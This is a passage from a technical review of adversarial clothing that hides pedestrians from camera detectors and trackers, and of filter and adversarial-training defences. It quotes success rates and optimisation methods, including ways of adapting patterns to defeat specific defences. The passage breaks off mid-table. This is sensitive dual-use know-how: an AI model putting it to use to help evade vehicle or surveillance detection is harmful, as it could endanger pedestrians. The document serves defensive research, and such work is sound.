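The most detailed tests of distance and motion come from work on surveillance. *AdvSerial* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) presents an outfit designed to hide people from cameras on poles and buildings. Like *AdvReal*, with which it shares some authors, it optimises the pattern on photographs and rendered figures together, but it adds eight-frame sequences in which the figure moves.

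The new part of the loss penalises the detector's recovery after a run of misses. Each frame gets a score *S* between 0 and 1, which is close to 1 when the detector's confidence is well below the threshold. The optimisation maximises a weighted average of these scores, and the weight of frame *t* in a sequence of *T* frames is

*w*(*t*) = α^(*T*−*t*) × (1 + λ × *r*(*t*)),

where *r*(*t*) is roughly the number of consecutive misses just before frame *t*, and α controls how much less the earlier frames count. If λ were 1 and α were also 1, a detection after seven misses would cost the attacker eight times as much as one in the first frame. In simulation, adding this term to the rest of the method raised the success rate against YOLOv5 from 86.35% to 89.85%.

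The researchers then printed the clothes and filmed people wearing them, with cameras 3 metres up indoors and 5 metres up outdoors. The smallest version of YOLOv5, with a confidence threshold of 0.5, missed the wearer in 392 of 525 images, which the paper gives as 74.8%, and its mean confidence fell from 84.30% to 39.38%.

Outdoors, the subjects walked at distances of 5 to 30 metres from the camera. Its wide lens implies a focal length of about 1,000 pixels, so a person at 30 metres was about 57 pixels high, roughly the height of a person at 38 metres in the car camera. This makes the test much more relevant to traffic than one at 3 metres. In good light, YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 mostly stayed below the threshold over the whole range. Faster R-CNN and Deformable DETR resisted the attack better at close range and worse as the person moved away, the pattern Lu and colleagues had found with stop signs.

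The detector found people in the printed clothes in 8.73% of frames when they stood still, 15.82% when they ran and 35.63% when they walked, compared with 100% in ordinary clothes. Huang and colleagues suggest that moving limbs cover parts of the pattern and expose parts of the body that it doesn't affect. In a separate test at 3 metres, the attack's success against YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 fell almost to zero from some angles behind the wearer.

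The simulated results depend heavily on the simulator. In one set of renderings, the outfit had a success rate near 100% for cameras looking down at up to 60 degrees. In another simulator, with cameras looking down at 60 degrees from 8 to 12 metres on a sunny day, the five versions of the pattern succeeded in only 29% to 46% of images, compared with 5.6% for ordinary clothes. On a clear night, ordinary clothes scored 30.6%, so poor detection in the dark explains part of the patterns' higher success rates at night (54% to 79%).

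Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, also optimise over whole walking sequences. They render a figure in a printed shirt, trousers and hat, simulate how the cloth swings, and give more weight to the frames in which the detector is most confident. With their settings, a frame with confidence 0.9 gets about five times the weight of one with confidence 0.1. This keeps the optimisation from concentrating on frames where the detector already misses the wearer while it still finds the wearer in a few others.

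The virtual camera is 4 metres from the figure and points down at 40 to 70 degrees. From that angle, a hat and the shoulders fill much of the view. A car's camera is usually lower than a pedestrian's head and points almost straight ahead, so it captures mainly the chest, the legs and the outline against the street. Clothes that work from above have therefore not been shown to work against a car's camera.

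### A missed frame is not a missed person

Suppose the car's camera takes 20 images a second. At 50 km/h it records about 28 images between 40 and 21 metres from the pedestrian. If a pattern hid the person in 90% of images, and the misses were independent, the chance of hiding them in all 28 would be only about 5%. Real misses come in runs because consecutive images are similar, so the true chance could be much higher. It can't be calculated from an average success rate per image alone.

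Zhou and colleagues measure the share of missed frames in each video and average it over the videos. Two 100-frame videos with 90 misses each would both score 90%, even if the detector found the person in the last ten frames of one and in every tenth frame of the other. A car could behave very differently in the two cases. A second measure in the paper, the average confidence over the frames where the detector is most certain, at least shows how visible the person was at the worst moments for the attacker.

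Most systems that process video also have a tracker, which links boxes from one frame to the next. It can predict where a person has moved and keep tracking them through a short gap in detections. But to avoid reacting to noise, a tracker may ignore a new object until the detector has found it several times. A tracker that required three detections in a row would register the person in the first of these two videos but never in the second.

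The walking result for AdvSerial is a more realistic example. If the detector finds the person in 36% of frames, independently each time, the chance of three detections in a row within 28 frames is about 59%. A pattern that hides someone in almost two-thirds of frames might therefore not stop the tracker from registering them. If the tracker needed only one detection, the pattern would almost certainly fail.

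Huang and colleagues tested four trackers. In this table, the success rate is for tracking rather than single frames, and the gap is the longest run of frames in which the tracker lost the person.

| Tracker | Success rate, ordinary clothes | Success rate, AdvSerial | Longest gap, ordinary clothes | Longest gap, AdvSerial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSort | 7.69% | 56.72% | 10 frames | 74 frames |
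| ByteTrack | 8.46% | 89.46% | 8 frames | 47 frames |
| QDTrack | 14.62% | 29.23% | 13 frames | 13 frames |
| SiamRPN++ | 4.62% | 6.15% | 6 frames | 8 frames |

DeepSort and ByteTrack depend on the detector's boxes, so long runs of misses leave them with nothing to link. At 25 frames a second, 74 frames last about three seconds, and a car at 50 km/h covers 41 metres in that time. QDTrack also compares the appearance of image regions over time and lost far less. SiamRPN++ matches each new frame against a stored picture of the target without using a person detector. The pattern hardly affected it, but a user or another system must first locate the person, so a car couldn't rely on it to find new pedestrians.

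The researchers also tested Sparse4D-v3, which combines several cameras over time to place objects in three dimensions, on a small set of driving scenes. AdvSerial raised the success rate from 36.01% to 65.84%, but the system was already missing more than a third of its targets with no attack. Average precision fell only from 59.97% to 51.91%. An older T-shirt pattern did nearly as well, with a success rate of 64.61%, so the result is weak evidence that optimising over sequences gives an advantage.

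### From the detector to the brakes

Many automated cars also carry radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. A printed shirt doesn't change the shape of the body underneath, so lidar can still register an obstacle when the camera software finds no person. The car may then brake for the obstacle, but it may also react less carefully than it would to a known pedestrian, for instance by not expecting it to step off the kerb. Cars that rely on cameras alone don't have a second sensor to detect the obstacle.

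Braking also depends on how much evidence the driving software requires. If it requires several firm detections, a pattern that interrupts detection without preventing it entirely can still delay braking.

Only a test in which the car responds to what it sees can show how these factors affect its driving. Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in CARLA in *Dynamic Deception*. The other studies in this section measured detectors or, for AdvSerial, detectors and trackers. The pedestrians in *Dynamic Deception* wear shirts meant to look like a stop sign to the car, so that it stops for no reason, whereas a hiding attack aims to keep the wearer from being detected.

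The researchers optimised small changes to a picture of a red camellia to make YOLOv5 detect the flower as a stop sign. On test images this worked 32.57% of the time, compared with 0.66% for the plain flower. They then put the pattern on simulated pedestrians at a junction from which they had removed the real stop sign. To drive the car, they chose SimLingo, a program that uses a language model to interpret camera images, because it was the only one of 27 available driving programs that reliably obeyed stop signs.

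One pedestrian with the whole pattern never stopped the car, whether standing or walking. In the second version of the attack, the researchers split the pattern between two pedestrians, who lined up so that the halves joined in the camera's view. The combined image was larger, but the attack still failed in all ten runs when the pair stood still. When they walked along the pavement at about the car's speed and stayed in view, the car came to a full stop in five of ten runs.

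A plain camellia on the same two walking pedestrians stopped the car in three runs, and ordinary shirts did so in one. With so few runs, these differences could easily be chance. The researchers apply Fisher's exact test only to the detection counts. Applied to the stops, it gives p ≈ 0.65 for five against three and p ≈ 0.14 for five against one. The experiment supports the claim that two moving pedestrians affect the car more than one does (five stops against none, p ≈ 0.03), but it doesn't show that the adversarial changes to the flower contributed anything.

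Its clearest result is the gap between what the program reports and what the car does. With a single standing pedestrian in the adversarial shirt, SimLingo reported a stop sign 18.2 times per run on average and a pedestrian only 3.5 times. Anyone counting only wrong detections would have judged the attack a success, but the car never made a full stop for a sign. Even with no pedestrians in view, SimLingo reported about six stop signs per run near the junction.

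Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues found that size was one reason for the failures, because the car stopped when they enlarged a single pedestrian until the pattern was as big as a real stop sign. Time was probably another, because the walking pair kept the pattern in view for longer and the car had already slowed before it reached the junction. Both reasons probably apply to hiding attacks too, since a few misses on a small, distant figure leave the car time to correct itself.

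A hiding attack could still have worse consequences than these false stops. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues describe how the earlier *Driving into Danger* (2023) put patterned clothes on simulated pedestrians in CARLA to make a driving program speed up and hit them. They object that the pedestrian stood still in the middle of the road, facing the car, which gave the camera an unrealistically large and steady view of the pattern. A fairer test would have the pedestrian step out from the pavement, and would compare the number of collisions with the number in the same scene when the pedestrian wears ordinary clothes.

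## Defences that filter the image, and attacks adapted to them

Engineers can defend a detector without changing its weights by removing the adversarial pattern from the image before detection, or by limiting the pattern's effect on the network's internal features. These defences often help against a square patch but mostly fail against a patterned outfit, either because they don't find the pattern or because removing it also removes most of the person.

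### Finding the patch and painting over it

*Segment and Complete* (SAC; Liu, Levine and colleagues, 2021) trains a second network, a patch segmenter, to label every pixel as patch or background. SAC then blacks out the patch pixels and passes the rest of the image to the detector.

The segmenter may miss part of a patch, and the rest could still work, so SAC has a second step that assumes the patch is a square of one of a few sizes, from 25 to 125 pixels wide on photographs from the COCO dataset. The software compares the segmenter's output with every possible such square. It blacks out a square if the number of pixels where the two disagree is at most a fraction γ of the square's area. Suppose the patch is 100 pixels wide and γ is 0.3. If the segmenter finds 8,000 of the patch's 10,000 pixels and wrongly marks 500 outside it, the disagreement is 2,500 pixels, or 25% of the area, so the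 software blacks out the whole patch. To cover patches of other shapes, the software also blacks out whatever the segmenter marked.

On COCO photographs with one 100-pixel patch each, mean average precision over all object classes was 14.4% with no defence and 44.0% with SAC, even though the attacker knew about SAC. On unaltered images it was 49.0%. Most of the gain came from training the segmenter on patches optimised to fool it. Without that training and the square-completion step, the score was 18.7%. This test is easier than one with patches on people's chests, because the patches sat at random places in the image and many of them probably didn't touch the objects they affected.

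*PatchZero* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) also trains a network to find patch pixels, but without assuming anything about the patch's shape or size. It then fills those pixels with the dataset's average colour. The method still depends on the patch's appearance, because the network learns that patches are more heavily textured than natural scenes.

Xu and colleagues also measured how well a perfect filter would work. On PASCAL VOC, a standard set of photographs with 20 kinds of object, the attack cut AP50 from 76.4% to 10.9%. Covering exactly the patch pixels raised it to 68.8%, and the remaining loss of about 8 points came from the patches hiding parts of objects. PatchZero reached 66.1% when the attacker ignored the filter and 60.0% when the attacker took it into account. It sometimes missed patches whose texture resembled the background, which suggests it would work less well against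 camouflage.

Jedi locates patches using entropy, a measure of how varied the pixel values are within a small window. A busy patch has higher entropy than a plain wall. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* says that Jedi marks the high-entropy windows, completes the mask with a small network and paints over the region. This works only if the patch is busier than the scene around it. IDBD, a related defence, combines entropy with a measure of how sharply neighbouring pixels differ.

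### Smoothing the image and clipping features

Local gradient smoothing (LGS) measures how sharply pixel values change across the image and weakens the areas where they change most, without first identifying a patch. The assumption is that the pattern's effect comes from fine, high-contrast detail. Real objects have such detail too, and in Liu and colleagues' tests LGS lowered mean average precision on unaltered images from 49.0% to 42.7%.

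Feature norm clipping (FNC) caps the norm of the feature vector (the square root of the sum of its squared values) at each position in the network's feature maps. This norm is usually larger where there is a patch. The defence is based on the assumption that an adversarial region needs abnormally strong features to outweigh everything else.

In the simplified sum used earlier to explain hiding attacks, the head and the limbs each contributed +2 and the adversarial torso contributed −5. If a defence limits every contribution to between −2 and +2, the total becomes +2 and the confidence 0.88, so the detector finds the person. But a full adversarial outfit can make the torso and the limbs contribute −2 each. The total is then −2 and the confidence 0.12, although no region exceeds the limit.

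### Masking with a guarantee

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) defends against patches without locating them. It draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image, evenly spaced. For each line, it blacks out one side and runs an ordinary detector on the other, then does the reverse. This produces 120 partial images in addition to the original. Unless a patch is nearly as large as the image, some of the partial images contain none of it, so the patch can't change the detector's output on those.

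The software must then remove duplicate boxes without letting the attacker exploit this step. It drops a box found in a partial image only if a box of the same class from the full image covers more than 60% of it. Suppose a person's true box covers 4,000 square pixels, and the detector finds the legs in a patch-free partial image and draws a 2,000-square-pixel box inside the true one. If the software keeps this box, the output covers half of the true box. If the software drops it, a person box from the full image must cover more than 1,200 square pixels of it, or 30% of the true box. Either way, the output includes a person box in the right place.

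Researchers can check this condition for every position of a patch of a given size. Certified recall is the share of objects that no such patch can hide, even if the attacker knows everything about the defence. For a square patch covering 1% of the image, Xiang and colleagues certified 68.0% of the objects in PASCAL VOC when the patch was far from the object and 55.2% when it was close. When the patch could lie on the object, as a shirt print does, they certified only 22.5%. These figures count any overlap between the box and the object as a detection. AP50 on unaltered images fell slightly, from 93.9% to 92.6%.

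The guarantee doesn't extend to clothing that covers the body, because a partial image without any of the outfit would show little more than the wearer's head. Several separate patches are also a problem, since one mask has to remove them all. Xiang and colleagues tried combining masks in pairs to handle two patches, but 120 masks make 7,140 pairs.

*Adversarial Background*, a 2025 conference poster by Onoda, Tsuruoka and colleagues, presents an attack that covers the whole scene with an adversarial texture, so every partial image still contains some of it. In simulation, the attack reduced a small YOLOv5 model's recall for people by 43 points without a defence and by 35 points with ObjectSeeker. This is consistent with ObjectSeeker's guarantee, which doesn't cover such an attack. When displayed on a 70-inch monitor, the texture prevented detection in 70% of video frames. An attacker on the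 street would need to control the background, which is much harder than wearing an adversarial shirt.

### How attackers adapt to a filter

Many filters disrupt the gradient, which a white-box attacker uses to work out how to change each pixel of a pattern. For example, SAC marks a pixel as part of a patch if its estimated probability is above 0.5, and a small change to the image usually doesn't alter that decision. The gradient is then zero, so the attacker can't use it to improve the pattern, even though a pattern that defeats the filter may exist.

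The standard way around this is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Attackers run the real filter on the image, but replace it with a smooth approximation when they calculate which way to change the pixels. If the filter is mild, they can do this calculation as if the filter left the image unchanged.

Liu and colleagues used this shortcut on three simple filters. With 100-pixel patches made for the undefended detector, mean average precision was 37.2% with JPEG compression, 38.1% with blurring and 35.2% with LGS. With patches adapted to the filters, the scores fell to 18.0%, 17.5% and 15.9%, close to the 14.4% for a detector with no defence, so most of the apparent protection had depended on the attacker ignoring the filter.

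SAC lost only one point in the same comparison, from 45.0% to 44.0%. That result depends on how strong the adaptive attack was, and Xu and colleagues believe the approximation used against SAC was weaker than the one they used against PatchZero.

*PBCAT* independently compares nine defences that do not change the detector's weights, using Faster R-CNN and attacks adapted to each defence. The table gives AP50 for people. AdvPatch is pasted onto photographs, and the two clothing textures are applied to rendered figures. UDF surrounds the image with an optimised frame, APE clips features only in suspicious regions, and NAPGuard is a network that draws boxes around patches.

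| Defence | Unaltered photographs | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 37.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Jedi | 92.3% | 64.4% | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| SAC | 96.2% | 57.1% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| FNC | 96.8% | 53.0% | 6.0% | 5.8% |
| APE | 96.2% | 47.9% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| NAPGuard | 96.1% | 47.0% | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| IDBD | 95.1% | 43.2% | 2.9% | 0.4% |
| PatchZero | 96.2% | 38.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
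| LGS | 95.9% | 24.1% | 3.9% | 4.3% |
| UDF | 69.1% | 19.3% | 2.2% | 5.8% |

Six of the nine defences gave a real improvement against the patch. The paper describes SAC as the best of them, but Jedi did better in the paper's own figures. LGS and UDF did worse than no defence, so adding a filter can help an attacker who adapts to it. The researchers had to reimplement LGS, APE and PatchZero from their published descriptions, and a faulty reimplementation might explain why PatchZero did so much worse in these tests than in its original paper.

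That doubt matters much less for the clothing textures, because no defence kept more than 6.0% against them. AD-YOLO, a detector with a separate class for patches, scored 0.5% and 0.2%.

The textures violate most of the assumptions behind these filters. Some filters assume a square patch of known size, which an outfit is not. The textures' designers already penalise fine detail, which leaves less for LGS to smooth. AdvCaT uses only a few colours in broad areas, so its entropy may be no higher than that of the surrounding scene. Even a filter that found every adversarial pixel would have to cover the wearer from neck to ankles, leaving the detector only the head and hands to work with.

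### One outfit against nine defences

*A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (October 2025) first tested AdvPatch at different patch sizes against a Faster R-CNN protected by FNC. At the usual size, the patch covers about 12% of the box around a person who is 2.5 times as tall as they are wide. FNC kept AP50 above 53% at that size, even against an adapted patch, compared with 37.3% for the undefended detector. When the patch was 1.5 times as wide and covered about 26% of the box, FNC no longer significantly protected the detector against the adapted version, though it still kept AP50 above 60% against patches made for the undefended detector.

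A huge board is impractical to carry around, so the researchers moved on to clothes. They used AdvCaT's rendering method without its camouflage restriction and optimised every pixel of the cloth. They shifted the texture slightly at each step so that the pattern would tolerate tailoring errors and different body shapes.

They tested eight of the nine defences in the table above, all except PatchZero, and also a Faster R-CNN with l∞ adversarial training at a limit of 4/255.

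A texture made for the undefended detector cut AP50 to 7.59% or less for all eight filters. Only the adversarially trained detector resisted it, with an AP50 of 62.65%. When the researchers adapted the texture to that detector, that detector's AP50 fell to 5.97%, but AP50 rose to 22.30% with FNC and 24.18% with Jedi. Each of these single-target textures therefore left at least one defence partly working.

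To close this gap, the researchers optimised one texture against three detectors at once: one undefended, one with FNC and one adversarially trained. They printed it on cloth and had the cloth made into a shirt and trousers. Two actors turned in front of a camera 4 metres away, and the researchers counted the attack as successful in a frame if no person box with confidence above 0.5 had an IoU over 0.5.

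| Defence | Rendered AP50, combined texture | Physical success rate, clothes made for undefended detector | Physical success rate, combined texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.19% | 96.09% | 96.09% |
| Adversarial training (l∞) | 11.08% | 5.47% | 64.84% |
| IDBD | 0.76% | 25.00% | 69.53% |
| UDF | 1.65% | 72.66% | 81.25% |
| LGS | 1.19% | 28.12% | 82.81% |
| Jedi | 17.24% | 78.91% | 87.50% |
| APE | 0.36% | 92.19% | 94.53% |
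| SAC | 0.60% | 96.09% | 96.09% |
| NAPGuard | 0.60% | 96.09% | 96.09% |
| FNC | 3.71% | 95.31% | 98.44% |

The combined outfit succeeded in at least 64.84% of frames against each of the nine defences. The researchers optimised it against only two of them, so it transferred to the other seven, and an attack adapted to one of those seven might succeed more often. For all four sets of clothes in the trial, the success rates against SAC and NAPGuard were identical to those with no defence. The most likely explanation is that neither filter recognised the real clothes as a patch.

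SAC also made people in harmless clothes harder to detect. On rendered figures in clothes of random colours, AP50 fell from 88.52% without a defence to 48.46% with SAC, probably because SAC blacked out large parts of the outfits. A filter tuned to catch whole garments could easily hide people in ordinary clothes with busy patterns from the detector.

The physical trial was small. Its published percentages are consistent with a total of 128 frames, many of them nearly alike, so a difference of a few percentage points between two defences means little. The trial had no control outfit with an ordinary pattern, and the IoU cut-off of 0.5 may have inflated the success rates. Still, the jumps for the adversarially trained detector (from 5.47% to 64.84%) and for LGS are far too large for these weaknesses to explain.

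From the front, the combined outfit succeeded more than 80% of the time against every defence, but most defences worked better from the side. Averaged over all angles, the success rate fell as distance increased, except against Jedi and the adversarially trained detector. It stayed above 20% at every distance tested. However, the main results come from 4 metres, and a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h needs 21 metres to stop.

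### What filters still offer

A filter can be useful to a company that can't easily change its detector. In *Fight Fire with Fire*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2023) point out that rebuilding and redeploying a mature model is expensive. Their defence adds a small picture called a canary, such as a zebra, near any place where the detector finds weak evidence of a person. They optimise the canary to be easy to detect in normal images but hard to detect near an adversarial patch. If the detector misses the canary, the software raises an alarm.

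Feng and colleagues choose the canary and its position at random, so an attacker can't optimise against one fixed arrangement. In tests on 688 images, adaptive attacks failed to bypass the defence completely. The check takes about 0.1 seconds per image, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres. Checking one image at a time, the defence could process only about half the images from a camera that takes 20 a second.

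The amount of computation these defences need varies widely. PatchZero took 12 minutes to process 50,000 images, compared with 8 minutes for a classifier alone. ObjectSeeker runs the detector 121 times per image by default, although Xiang and colleagues cut the delay to 40 milliseconds with eight graphics cards and other optimisations.

The best practical argument for filters is that many attackers won't adapt. Against real clothes designed to fool the undefended detector, IDBD and LGS cut the attack success rate from 96% to 25% and 28%, a large benefit for software that needs no retraining. But once someone has optimised a pattern against many defences, anyone can print it, and the 2025 study showed that a single outfit can work against many of them.

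Researchers have therefore turned to changing the detector itself. The combined outfit had its lowest success rate against adversarial training, and in *PBCAT*'s comparison the best adversarially trained detectors kept far more of their accuracy against clothing textures than any filter did. Adversarial training also avoids the filters' dilemma, because the detector can learn to recognise the wearer with the pattern still in view.

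## How adversarial training of a detector works

Adversarial training alters each photograph to raise the detector's error, then adjusts the detector's weights to lower the error on the altered photograph. The correct bounding boxes stay the same, so the detector learns to find people despite the changes.

### The min-max objective

For an image classifier, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, write the goal as

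min over θ of E[ max over δ of *L*( *f*(*x* + δ; θ), *y* ) ], where ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here *x* is a training image, *y* is its correct label, and *f* is the network with weights θ. The loss *L* grows as the network's output gets further from the label. δ is a change to the image, ε limits its size, and E is the average over the training images. The inner maximization attacks the network while its weights stay fixed, and the outer minimization trains the network on the resulting images.

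For a detector, the label is a list of boxes with their classes. *PBCAT* adds a mask that confines the change to a patch:

min over θ of E[ max over δp of *L*d( *f*(*x* + δp ⊙ *M*; θ), *y* ) ], where ‖δp ⊙ *M*‖∞ ≤ β.

The mask *M* equals 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere. The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, so the patch change δp has no effect outside the patch. *L*d is the detector's training loss. The limit β can be much larger than ε, up to the full brightness range, because a printed patch doesn't have to be invisible.

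Nobody can calculate the inner maximum exactly for a large network. The usual approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the pixels in small steps. With a limit of 4/255 and a step of 1/255, one round of training on a photograph of a pedestrian goes like this:

1. The software runs the detector on the photograph and calculates the loss.
2. For every pixel, it calculates whether a brighter value would raise or lower the loss.
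3. It moves each pixel by 1/255 in the direction that raises the loss, and cuts back any total change above 4/255.
4. It repeats these three steps, for example seven times.
5. It runs the detector on the altered photograph and adjusts the weights to lower the loss, with the pedestrian's true box still as the correct answer.

After a weight update, the old adversarial changes may no longer fool the detector, so new ones have to be calculated for the next update. With seven attack steps, each update takes eight passes through the network instead of one.

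### Why detectors cost more to train than classifiers

Training on patches also requires a search for the positions where a patch does the most damage. Wu and colleagues slide a plain grey rectangle across each image, keep the position that raises the loss most, and then optimize the pixels inside it with projected gradient descent (PGD). A faster version tries only the 10 to 30 positions where the loss is most sensitive to the pixels.

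Their classifier also resisted patterns of other shapes. On 40 photographs of stop signs with adversarial stickers, it was right more than 90% of the time, or about 85% with the faster search. The best classifier with l∞ training was right less than 50% of the time against the stronger attacks.

Each of those images contained a single sign or face. With 30 positions and 30 PGD steps, the faster search takes about 60 passes per image. *PBCAT* estimates that adapting this method to a detector would require computation proportional to the number of objects, which would mean 420 passes for a photograph of seven people. This estimate is probably too high, because one backward pass gives the gradient for every pixel, so the software could optimise all seven patches together. But even 60 passes take a lot of computation at the image sizes that detectors use. PBCAT's training images are up to 1333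 by 800 pixels, about 21 times as many pixels as the 224-by-224 face images in Wu and colleagues' experiments.

*Defending Object Detection Networks Against Adversarial Patch Attacks* (Gittings, Schneider and Collomosse, 2021) uses a second network to produce the patches, and training alternates between improving that network and improving the detector. The defense is against patches that make a detector report an object that isn't there, the opposite of a hiding attack.

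Patches made for an undefended Faster R-CNN cut its mean average precision to 3.86%. The adversarially trained version scored 33.06% on the same patches, close to its 36.39% on patches of random noise. But when the researchers optimised new patches against the trained detector, it scored only 5.63%. They suggest the generator hadn't produced enough different attacks during training. The detector had apparently learned to resist only the kind of patch it was trained on.

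### Training on small changes to the whole image

The simplest adversarial training for detectors uses l∞ perturbations and no patches. The strongest version in *PBCAT*'s comparison is AdvOD (Li, Chen and Hu, 2025). AdvOD starts with a backbone (the part of the network that extracts features from the image) already adversarially trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It then trains the whole detector on altered images from the COCO dataset.

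Adversarial training works very well against the attacks it is meant for. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* tested AdvOD's Faster R-CNN against NumbOD, an attack that makes imperceptible changes to the image. Its AP50 for people was 93.31%, compared with 12.25% for an ordinary Faster R-CNN.

AdvOD also helps against some printed patterns, although its training images contain none. If no small change anywhere in the image can affect the output much, a visible pattern probably needs more contrast to hide a person. The spectral study found some evidence for this. AdvPatch patterns made for an ordinary detector had about the same contrast as normal image content at the coarsest scale measured, while those made for the l∞-trained detector had much more than normal content at every scale.

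The protection has limits. Against AdvTshirt, an older attack with a larger patch on a deformable T-shirt, AdvOD's AP50 was 9.59%, barely above the 8.93% of an undefended detector. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* reduced an l∞-trained detector's AP50 to 5.97% with an unrestricted clothing texture.

### How PBCAT makes its training images

PBCAT combines visible patches with faint changes to the whole image. Suppose a person's box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high.

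First, the software randomly positions a square patch, usually near the middle of the box. The position varies because the network could otherwise use the patch to locate the box. The side of the square is √2/5, or about 28%, of the box's diagonal. In this example, the patch is 30 pixels wide and covers 23% of the box.

The software then divides the square into an 8-by-8 grid of sub-patches, each about 4 pixels wide. It calculates the average size of the loss gradient in each sub-patch and keeps the 32 with the largest averages, where a change should do the most damage. These cover about 12% of the box, roughly the same share as AdvPatch covers on a person of this shape, but they are scattered instead of forming a solid square.

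Inside these sub-patches, each pixel may change by up to 64/255, a quarter of the brightness range. The software also changes every pixel in the image by up to 4/255. Each box has a 50% chance of getting a patch, so the detector also learns from objects without one.

To save time, PBCAT uses a technique called free adversarial training. A single backward pass through the network can supply the gradients for changing both the pixels and the weights, so PBCAT updates both after each pass. It uses the same batch of images eight times in a row so that the patch can develop, and eight steps of 8/255 are just enough to reach the limit of 64/255. To limit the total computation, it makes correspondingly fewer passes through the whole dataset.

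Training Faster R-CNN with PBCAT took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 34 hours for AdvOD. *PBCAT* attributes most of the difference to selecting patch locations on the CPU. Both methods start with an adversarially trained backbone from earlier work, and these times don't include its training. No such backbone was available for the YOLO family, so *PBCAT* leaves YOLO out of its experiments.

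### Results on Faster R-CNN

The table gives AP50 for people under the adapted attacks from *PBCAT*'s comparison of filters. MTD is an older l∞ method, which the researchers trained without the special backbone.

| Training | Unaltered photographs | AdvPatch | Unaltered renderings | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2% | 37.3% | 86.4% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| l∞ (MTD) | 92.3% | 54.6% | 89.4% | 1.4% | 34.5% |
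| l∞ (AdvOD) | 95.9% | 56.1% | 92.5% | 30.5% | 39.6% |
| PBCAT | 95.4% | 77.6% | 92.5% | 60.2% | 56.4% |

PBCAT scores about twice as high as AdvOD against AdvTexture and 17 points higher against AdvCaT. PBCAT's training images contain no adversarial clothing, and its patches go on all 80 kinds of object in COCO, so the detector must have learned something more general than how to resist one pattern. AdvOD scores much higher than MTD against AdvTexture, which suggests that the backbone matters a great deal, although the two methods also differ in other ways.

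A score of 60.2% is still far below the 92.5% on unaltered renderings. AdvTexture and AdvCaT restrict the attacker's choice of pattern, and *PBCAT* doesn't test an unrestricted texture, so the detector's worst-case score could be considerably lower.

The researchers also tested patches covering 1% to 5% of each box on COCO photographs. AP50 for people was 17.5% with ordinary training, 30.1% with AdvOD and 34.5% with PBCAT. They optimised the patches separately for each photograph, which an attacker on the street couldn't do because they can't know in advance which image a car's camera will record.

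Patterns made for a different detector are much less effective. Two patch attacks optimised on an ordinary Faster R-CNN cut its AP50 to 31.7% and 54.4%, but the version trained with PBCAT still scored 90.9% and 86.3%.

The evidence from real clothes is weaker. PBCAT tested its detector on four videos of people in AdvTexture and AdvCaT outfits and reports that it found the wearers in most frames, but gives no counts. The spectral study used 192 frames for each outfit and measured an AP50 of 99.01% and 100% for l∞ training alone. These clothes were optimised against an undefended Faster R-CNN, so l∞ training seems to be enough when the attacker doesn't adapt to the defence.

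Xiaolin Hu of Tsinghua University co-authored both clothing attacks, as well as AdvOD, *PBCAT* and the spectral study. The researchers therefore probably implemented the attacks correctly, but their results are not independent.

### Which parts of PBCAT matter

The PBCAT researchers also trained versions of Faster R-CNN with parts of the method removed or changed. The table combines their results with those for ordinary training and AdvOD.

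| Attack used in training | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Square patches only | 35.4% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Global changes only (AdvOD) | 56.1% | 30.5% | 39.6% |
| Global changes and square patches | 72.8% | 24.9% | 19.5% |
| Global changes and a random half of the sub-patches | 59.0% | 14.2% | 47.0% |
| Global changes and the half with the largest gradients (PBCAT) | 77.6% | 60.2% or 63.3% | 56.4% |

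The paper gives the full method's score against AdvTexture as 60.2% in the introduction and main results, but as 63.3% in two of the ablation tables. The difference is too small to affect the conclusions here.

Training on square patches alone gave no protection, even against a square patch. *PBCAT* doesn't explain this. The training patches may be too weak. They can change a pixel by only a quarter of the brightness range and are optimised for just a few steps, whereas AdvPatch can use any colour and is optimised for much longer. The detector may learn to resist only the weaker patches, much as Gittings and colleagues' detector resisted familiar patches but not new ones.

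Training on square patches as well as global changes helped against AdvPatch but seems to have weakened the detector against both clothing textures. This comparison is only approximate, because AdvOD's detector comes from a separate training run. Choosing sub-patches by gradient raised the AdvTexture score from 24.9% to at least 60.2%, so most of PBCAT's advantage against clothing depends on this selection.

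The scores also depend on the selection settings. Keeping 30% of the sub-patches instead of 50% reduced the AdvTexture score to 43.7%, and keeping 70% reduced it to 19.0%. Treating every pixel as its own sub-patch reduced the AdvTexture score to 20.4% but raised the AdvCaT score slightly, to 59.4%.

Larger patches didn't help either. With 16 sub-patches, doubling the patch's width cut AP50 from 78.3% to 63.4% against AdvPatch and from 50.8% to 24.6% against AdvTexture. In the example above, the doubled patch would be 61 pixels wide, wider than the person's box. *PBCAT* suggests that such large changes destroy too much of the object for the network to learn from.

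The researchers compared these settings on the same three attacks used for their main results and reported only one score per setting. Some of PBCAT's advantage may therefore come from settings that happen to suit these attacks. Testing each setting against new clothing attacks, with several training runs, would show how large this effect is.

### Other detectors and the cost in accuracy

PBCAT's results are less consistent on FCOS and on DN-DETR, a later version of DETR. The researchers trained these two detectors with smaller and weaker patches.

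| Detector | Training | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | Ordinary | 53.9% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
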